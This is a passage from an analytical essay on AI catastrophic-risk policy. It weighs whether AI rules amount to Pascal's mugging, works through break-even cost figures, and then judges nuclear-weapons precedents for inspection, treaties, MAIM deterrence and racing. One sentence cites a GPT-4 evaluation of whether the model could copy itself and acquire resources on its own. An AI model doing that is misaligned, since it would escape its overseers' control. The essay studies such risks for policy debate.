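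This reply is weaker against the mugger's offer, which is finite. We can also imagine a being who would kill people if the money were paid, but its threat cancels the mugger's only if the two are exactly equally probable. Otherwise even the slightest difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines which choice has the higher expected value.

The philosopher Neil Manson found that one version of the precautionary principle has the same structure as Pascal's wager. According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Manson holds that every version specifies a kind of damage, a required level of knowledge and a remedy. In the version he calls the catastrophe principle, the damage is a catastrophe, and it need only be possible. Like the wager, this version demands action however improbable the harm is, and it is open to the same reply,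 because the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. For instance, a national ban on training frontier models might conceivably leave the lead to a more reckless country, in which case the principle would both require the ban and forbid it.

A precautionary principle can avoid this contradiction by requiring more evidence of danger. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence it requires, the less useful it is under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation people wanted it for.

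The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle in another way. He recommends choosing the option with the best worst case only under four conditions, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be credible. The last condition excludes the mugger's threat. The second is the hardest to meet for AI, since many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth it might bring.

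### The charge against AI rules

Broughel makes one form of the charge in advising regulators to "avoid Pascal's mugging". The writer Cory Doctorow makes another in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), written after he shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager".

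By Doctorow's own account, however, Bengio is very certain that AI will soon become superhuman and do great harm unless people get it under control. Someone that certain does not need a wager, which is meant to work even when the feared outcome is very unlikely. Doctorow thinks current techniques will not lead to intelligence at all. The two disagree mostly about how likely the danger is, and the comparison with Pascal cannot settle that.

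A different objection is that nobody knows the probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. The probability in their example is high but has no basis. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses too, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The reply in *Lawfare* is that this standard would invalidate a large share of existing law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the present level of concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. It challenges recent versions of one of the two main arguments for that risk,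 which is that AI systems will seek power.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour shows how a mugger could use research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery whose beer the descendant is drinking also makes vaccines and needs another £2 to keep its factory's electricity on, so buying the stranger a pint would save the world.

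Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, the rest of the story a one in a million chance, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. But the stranger has brought academic papers estimating that about ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause. That lowers the expected benefit to 0.1 lives, which is still enough for him to buy the pint.

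The stranger then points out that everything Pascal does has some tiny chance of ending humanity. Driving to one shop rather than another might mean crashing into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched danger for the other shop and hopes that the two cancel out. They almost certainly do not cancel exactly, so he must compare such dangers every time he makes a choice.

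Balfour's dialogue is a serious problem for anyone who defends an AI rule by multiplying a tiny probability by the number of people who might live in the future, but much less of a problem for someone who counts only people alive now. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy with the appeal to future generations but has come to regard it as "an impractical detour". He sees little reason to argue about people a million years from now if AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

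### How small the probabilities are

Societies act on risks as small as one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure very rarely brings down an airliner. Even so, airliners have at least two engines, and pilots regularly practise for the loss of one. Astronomers look for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, although the chance of an impact large enough to devastate the planet is between about 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. These precautions may cost too much, but showing that would require comparing their costs with their benefits, not just labelling them a case of Pascal's mugging.

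Engineers have counted engine failures, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. The aviation analogy therefore answers the objection that a risk is too small to bother with, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the probability itself is made up.

The probabilities researchers give for an AI catastrophe are far above one in a million. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and people with strong forecasting records for a tournament of several months, in which they tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers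 in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median on most versions of the question was 5%. Both exercises predate the models of 2026.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports much higher figures from people who work on AI safety, commonly 10%, 20% or 50% within a decade. Its own guess is about 1%, which it notes is roughly the share of people with red hair. People who work on AI safety are not a neutral sample, since someone who thought the danger negligible would probably have chosen another job.

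These numbers show that the people worried about AI are mostly not relying on minute probabilities. They are much weaker evidence of the true risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second was worse. A good record on elections and wars therefore says little about whether someone exaggerates very rare events. (Whether past cases can supply better estimates is a separate question.)

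### A rule that costs $10 billion

Suppose that a rule on frontier models would cost the United States $10 billion and would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans. Value each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures that American agencies use when they assess safety rules. The rule breaks even if it reduces the probability by its cost divided by the value of what it protects:

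$10 billion ÷ (330 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.000003, or about 3 in a million.

The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. It still includes a very large number, as Pascal's mugging does, because 330 million lives at $10 million each come to $3.3 quadrillion, about a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. But the calculation can be done per person without that number. The rule costs each American about $30 and reduces their chance of dying in the catastrophe by 3 in a million. Agencies derive the value of a life from similar trades, such as the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs.

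The mugging also differs from this case because the mugger can always raise the offer to overcome Pascal's doubts. A supporter of the rule who counts only living Americans can count at most 330 million lives. If the risk turns out to be a thousand times smaller than expected, the case for the rule becomes a thousand times weaker, and the supporter cannot raise the stakes to compensate.

Häggström does a similar calculation for the whole world. A one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he thinks multiplying such a small probability by such a large loss comes close to Pascal's wager, and he does not treat the result as decisive.

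The break-even figure doesn't show whether the rule would achieve the reduction. A testing rule might achieve nothing because the tests miss the dangerous models, or it might increase the danger by driving work to less careful developers. To break even, the rule must remove only about one part in 3,300 of the risk if the risk without it is 1%, but nearly a third if that risk is 1 in 100,000. If the risk is below 3 in a million, even a rule that eliminated it would cost more than it was worth.

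The $10 billion also leaves out any benefits the rule delays, which could far exceed the cost of compliance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits and regulators will know more later. Suppose AI is about to save 100,000 American lives a year through better medicine, and the rule delays this by a year. At $10 million a life, the delay costs $1 trillion, and the break-even reduction rises to about 3 in 10,000. With a one-month delay, it would be about 3 in 100,000.

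*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* responds that opponents of early AI rules borrow Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle but leave out his exception. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Delaying medicines would still do harm, but the exception weakens the argument for waiting to regulate, which assumes that we will learn what we need to know before a catastrophe happens.

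### Whose action makes the difference

Whether an action is open to the charge of Pascal's mugging depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, not on how high that probability is. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for a wallet. Paying would be foolish despite the real danger, because the chance that it would make any difference is negligible. Citing a 10% risk of doom therefore does not by itself answer the charge.

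Individuals do face the problem of acting on very small probabilities. Someone who donates $1,000 to AI safety research may change the probability of catastrophe by less than one in a billion, or even increase it, since people in the field disagree about which projects do harm. But acting on a small chance of making a difference can still be reasonable. If 10,000 researchers together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each reduces it by one in a million on average, and if they all declined to help because one in a million is too small, the whole reduction would be lost. Similarly, one vote among ten million is very unlikely to decide an election, but if it does, it affects everyone in the country. Paying the stranger in Pascal's mugging, by contrast, does not contribute to any larger effort that works.

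A legislature is much closer to controlling the whole effort. Its rule binds every developer in its jurisdiction, so if the total risk is 1%, a well-designed rule would plausibly remove more than the one part in 3,300 needed to break even. That is an assumption about the rule and does not follow from the 1%. The rule would not cover developers in other countries, and some at home might evade it. An individual member has only one vote, but nobody would judge the rule by the chance that this vote is decisive.

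### Cut-offs for small probabilities

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. That is just high enough for Pascal to keep his wallet, since he put the chance that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, but it rules out none of the estimates for AI. Buffon's threshold would not exclude even the forecasters' 0.38%, but it would exclude a reduction of 3 in a million. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) seeks a principled threshold and concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

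Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people divide it up. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignored risks below 1 in a million and decided minute by minute would never take any precaution against it, just as someone who considered each road crossing separately might never look before stepping out. People could avoid this by applying the cut-off to a whole policy or lifetime, but the cut-off does not determine how long a period to consider.

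The same problem arises with risks that people decide to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the probability of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

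Some philosophers think that rejecting every long shot is worse than it seems. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson starts with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly makes it slightly less likely but vastly larger. If each step is an improvement, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is better than the guaranteed one. Anyone who denies this must accept that at some step, no increase in the benefit could compensate for a tiny drop in its probability.

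Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) argues that every theory of risky choice has an unwelcome consequence in a chain of gambles like this one. Someone who is certain to live one more year can swap that for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap looks attractive, but after 10,000 swaps the chance of getting anything at all is about 1 in 22,000. Reckless theories imply that the person should make every swap, while timid theories imply that they should stop at some point, however large the next prize. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

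Legislators mostly don't need to resolve the dispute over Pascal's mugging, because it concerns probabilities near zero and payoffs that can grow without limit. A 1% or even 0.1% risk to the people now alive is far larger than those probabilities, and the possible loss is limited.

### Promised benefits as the mugger's offer

Critics of AI companies can instead cast the companies as the mugger. In the same essay, Pluralistic puts spending on AI so far at more than $1.4 trillion and adds that Sam Altman wants another $2–3 trillion. Elon Musk has proposed enclosing the sun in solar panels to power AI. Doctorow asks of this wager, "how do you know when you've lost?" If superhuman AI fails to appear, its promoters can always say it needed more money, much as the mugger can always promise more happy days.

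Investors are free to lose their own money, but the argument has the same structure when companies use it to oppose a rule. Someone could claim that AI might one day make trillions of happy lives possible, and that even a minute chance of losing them through delay outweighs any present danger. Anyone who rejects Balfour's pub mugger must reject this argument too. McGinnis's argument from delayed benefits can avoid this objection if it rests on likely benefits to people now alive, such as the 100,000 lives a year in the example. Aaronson's 2% is not a mugging either. He accepts it partly because other dangers threaten humanity and AI might help to avert them, but he has to support that hope with evidence, as people who fear AI must do for their fears.

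### When the calculation might be wrong

Before the first test of a nuclear weapon, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a report dated the following year, three of them found ignition very unlikely, but concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and acquire resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks." In both cases the people in charge went ahead, and nothing terrible happened.

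Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question early on, insisted that there had never been any chance.

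Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but weapons designers made serious mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

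A similar question arose over the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on in 2008. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes or a strange form of matter that could consume the Earth. CERN's reviewers answered that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But whatever a cosmic ray creates would probably fly through the planet, while something created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists resolved this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have survived.

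Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider as their test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They did not argue that it was dangerous. Their point was that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, one in a thousand such reports contains a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe when a report is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Scientists need several independent arguments to make such a low figure believable, so that a single mistake cannot undo all of them. The case for the collider's safety had more than one, including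 the argument that similar events had occurred safely in nature for billions of years. No developer of a frontier model can point to a comparable record.

The possibility of error has much less effect on a high estimate. Suppose that someone argues for a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, and a sceptic is 99% sure that the argument is worthless. The remaining 1% still leaves the sceptic with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The sceptic would have to be more than 99.997% sure for even a perfect version of the $10 billion rule to fail the break-even test. If the rule also delayed the medical benefits by a year, being 99.7% sure would be enough.

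## Nuclear weapons as a precedent for international control

Governments have been trying to control nuclear weapons since 1945, so people who want international rules for AI can study the resulting plans, treaties and inspections. Hatz finds that models based on nuclear governance dominate AI proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Critics reply that the two technologies differ too much for the lessons to apply to AI. The nuclear analogy contains at least three claims, which both sides often treat as one argument: that the danger of AI is comparable, that inspecting the inputs to AI would work, and that rival states would agree to inspections.

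### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear experience. She left out those that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory closely, and those that made no recommendation for AI. The remaining 43 fall into four groups:

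- the early years of the technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for controlling it;
- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety rules within a country, such as laws that make the operators of nuclear plants liable for accidents up to a limit.

Hatz replies to critics that writers can borrow concepts, learn what to avoid and widen the range of policies under discussion even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison as a basis for policy mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Other critics point out that software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about AI's risks.

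Her answer works best when the analogy is used to widen the range of policies considered. In 1946 the United States formally proposed that an international body control atomic energy. That proposal disproves the claim that no great power would consider such control, even if uranium has little in common with software.

Borrowing a concept requires a closer likeness between nuclear weapons and AI, because the concept brings assumptions with it. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma from nuclear arms races, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, with features of patent races. In the model, spending more on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The result is informative because Stafford and colleagues changed the nuclear concept where AI differs.

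Lessons about what to avoid are drawn from either a difference or a similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, and chips are not radioactive. An argument based on this fact relies on a difference, as Hatz says, but it removes only one reason to expect inspection to succeed. The argument that a plan for AI would fail because the similar 1946 plan failed is an ordinary argument from analogy, and it is good only if whatever caused that failure is also present today.

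Hatz's review shows how researchers use the nuclear analogy. It was not designed to measure how often the analogy misleads them, and it could not do so because her selection rules exclude writers who reject the analogy without a detailed case study.

### Whether the danger is comparable

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further, saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

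Nuclear weapons are so dangerous because they let a very small force cause immense destruction. In March 1945, more than 300 American bombers burned Tokyo and killed over 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, describes this change in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The publication reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, who considered the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, but those of AI uncertain and changing.

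AI might also give a few people great destructive power, for example by helping them make a biological weapon, but Gibbons writes that the harm would occur after a model's release, when people use it for malicious ends. She quotes an essay in *Foreign Affairs* which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

Because the danger from an AI model depends on its release, Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases, one person can make a decision that harms millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming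 missiles. A company has weeks to decide whether to release a model, so the case for requiring a second person's approval is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Another objection concerns speed. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, likens AI to nuclear winter, the cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities, rather than to nuclear explosions. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race.

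Nuclear weapons prove that a technology can threaten everyone, but they add almost nothing to the case that advanced AI probably does, because a bomb's power follows from the physics of fission, which has no bearing on what a model can do. Only tests of AI models can show how much destructive power they now give their users. The differences in speed and route affect which precautions make sense, but they do not show that AI is safe. Comparing AI to electricity or computing does not settle how dangerous it is either. Both also transformed economies and armies, and neither threatened human extinction, so someone who picks nuclear weapons as the source case has already assumed that AI is unusually dangerous.

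### Uranium, chips and inspectors

Panda points out that the atomic bomb never depended on a single secret. Physicists in many countries could work out the principles, so governments focused on controlling the material. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, treats 25 kilograms of the uranium isotope in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a weapon. A country without nuclear weapons declares its stocks, and inspectors check that none has gone missing.

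In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed applying input controls, like those on nuclear material, to the specialised chips that train frontier models. Hatz explains that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, while data and algorithms are intangible. How well the analogy fits depends on which property of nuclear material one considers.

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
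|---|---|---|
| Is the input necessary? | No bomb without one of them | Large training runs need many chips, but better methods reduce the number |
| Is there a known dangerous amount? | Yes, set mostly by physics | No |
| Who makes it? | Operators of large, costly plants | A few companies at the most advanced level |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Radiation helps | Chips emit none, though large data centres are conspicuous |
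| Who holds it? | States, in weapons programmes | Mostly private companies |
| Does each new weapon or model need more? | Yes | No, anyone with the files can copy a trained model |

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AI models can be copied, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge has no direct nuclear parallel. Once someone publishes a trained model, controlling the chips used to train it can no longer stop the model from spreading. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it.

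The IAEA is also a doubtful template because it mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed accept inspection only at civilian sites that they volunteer. These five include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. An AI agency with the same powers could inspect almost every country, but in the countries that matter most it could inspect only the sites they volunteered. Even where the IAEA has full authority, it has missed weapons work. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

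Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent. Baker, who studied it in 2023, is fairly hopeful about verifying an AI treaty. According to Hatz, he argues that this could become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that states focus on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

Nuclear negotiations also show that states may not agree on how much verification to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical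 expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

Daley considers how a similar bargain might work for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would check those records against chip inventories. Special hardware could prove how a chip had been used without revealing the training process. Daley expects, however, that better analysis of the records would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets, and that protecting those secrets would leave more doubt. Opponents at home could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

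Nuclear inspection works because weapons require material that is measurable and hard to hide. Very large training runs are also hard to hide and need a great many chips, so the comparison supports the claim that two governments could verify declarations of such runs. There is no comparable measure of a model's danger, but this problem is manageable if officials revise the threshold as training methods improve. The more ambitious claim, that chip controls would permanently keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, fails because models are easy to copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful alternative analogy for private ownership. Its inspectors routinely visit private factories that make chemicals for ordinary purposes, so company ownership alone does not rule out inspection.

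### The Baruch Plan and the problem of agreement

Inspection works only if states admit the inspectors. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so the plan depended on the Soviet Union's goodwill.

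The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape them. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. Soviet diplomats wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the negotiations went on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the IAEA that followed in 1957 was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

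In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons from the years 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". Hatz lists the causes they give for its collapse as the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and domestic political manoeuvring. They also think the proposals were possible only because of two unusual conditions, the bomb's spectacular effect and a sense of international crisis. AI may not produce anything like Hiroshima before governments have to decide what to do about it.

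Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz also reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would view an AI treaty the same way if it locked in one country's lead. This lesson about fairness is reasonable only if better terms might have changed the outcome. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. If he would have rejected any plan that stopped that effort, the unfairness of this one was only an excuse for rejecting it.

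The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states agreed to work towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Panda expects a similar bargain over AI to be hard to reach, because it would have to satisfy the countries leading in AI, those close behind and those with little AI of their own.

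Daley identifies the most important difference, which is that the leading country may believe a large enough lead in AI would be permanent. A country that expects its advantage to be brief may accept monitoring in return for warning of what its rival is doing. But if it expects to keep its lead, monitoring would only help the rival catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also start from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, and oppose arms control agreements altogether. Others want a rapid move to détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers that followed the most dangerous years of the Cold War. They hope a slower race would also reduce the pressure on American AI companies to behave ruthlessly.

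The nuclear precedent supports only the conditional claim that bitter rivals can agree to limited measures when each can badly hurt the other and neither expects to win outright. It is disputed whether the United States and China are in that position over AI, and the inference would fail if either side believed it could win permanently. Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. States banned them in 1972 without any system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing the treaty. States may find it easier to agree on safety techniques than on limits, but Ding found in a 2024 study of American nuclear cooperation with Moscow and Beijing that sharing the more complex techniques required a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that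 governments should first learn to govern AI at home.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that threats could partly replace a treaty. Their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every country from trying to build such a system.

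Mutual assured destruction depended on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and on an attack being unmistakable. MAIM requires a state to strike before it has suffered any harm, so it must know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman doubts that this is possible. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the evidence. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, and Rehman thinks people might recognise it only gradually.

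The closest nuclear precedent for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, may be the preventive strike. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more effort into a secret nuclear programme. Neither case shows that sabotage would fail against AI, since hacking a data centre is less provocative than bombing a reactor, but they are less reassuring than the four decades in which the superpowers avoided nuclear war.

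Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states being willing to attack rivals' essential AI infrastructure, but deterrence theory can also support the opposite policy. As Hatz notes, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for such attacks.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

American officials use nuclear history more often to justify racing to develop AI than to justify restraint. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the competition over AI "Manhattan Project 2". His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Gibbons lists this framing among the parts of the analogy that most need closer study, along with command and control and the comparison between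 nuclear safety and AI safety.

The Manhattan Project belonged to the government. An article in the South China Morning Post contrasts it with the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that combines the resources of the Energy Department and technology companies, and calls the American state a "mere tenant" in the new programme. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* adds that the Manhattan Project built a bomb to win a war that Congress had declared. Several specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting objected that the comparison hides the most important fact for policy, which is that Washington is not the main builder of frontier models and so cannot manage them through central secrecy or direct control.

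Secrecy did not work very well for the Manhattan Project, even though the government had full control. Soviet spies obtained so much that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses this history to argue against leaving most AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, a plan that requires the leading developer to have time to spare. As Hatz summarises Ord's argument, the key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy harms deliberation within governments and the trust that cooperation needs. In one respect Ord's warning applies with more force to AI, because an AI company's main secret may be a finished model, which a thief can use at once,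 whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium.

The race with Germany was partly imaginary. Scientists and officials began the American project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. American intelligence didn't learn how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

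This is a weaker warning against an AI race than its opponents believe. The Americans could not have known in 1942 what Germany had decided, and waiting would have been a terrible mistake if the fear had been correct. The present competition is also real, since Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can examine. The stronger lesson comes from what happened after 1944, when the original reason for the project disappeared and the work continued. A government that starts an AI programme to beat a rival could decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

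### What one history can show

Ord cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun 1946 without Baruch's amendments to see whether Stalin would have signed. Successes are just as hard to explain as failures. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so may American promises to defend allies, the cost of a weapons programme, and luck. Someone who wants a similar treaty for AI needs to know how much this one contributed, but a single historical case is not enough to isolate its effect.

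Zaidi and Dafoe caution that they have only one case and that the historical record may be biased. Governments kept much of their nuclear work secret, and researchers have had far better access to American files than to Soviet ones, so it is easier to trace how Baruch's amendments came about than to establish what the Soviet government would have accepted.

Writers also choose which part of the history to use. In the early 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next talks on limiting missiles. Fifty years later, researchers use the same failure to advise on AI. Hatz observes that early studies of AI tended to look at the 1940s, while more recent ones look at inspections and treaties. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. Panda adds that experts still dispute the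 basic lessons of the nuclear age, including how deterrence works and whether leaders can control escalation.

A detailed history is much better evidence of how something can happen than of how often it does. The records of 1963 show how a dispute over a few inspections could help block a test ban, and AI negotiators can watch for similar disputes. Forecasting from such a record is riskier. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) studied why the Manhattan Project's scientists built a weapon they knew to be so dangerous, and heard similar reasons from AI developers today. He concludes that superintelligence is "extremely likely" to be built if it is feasible. The similarity makes that outcome easier to understand, but estimating its probability requires counting the cases in which people held back as well as those in which they went ahead. Even in the Second World War, the United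 States built the bomb while Germany, where fission was discovered, decided not to make a serious attempt.

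## Aircraft, medicines and banks as models for approval and inspection

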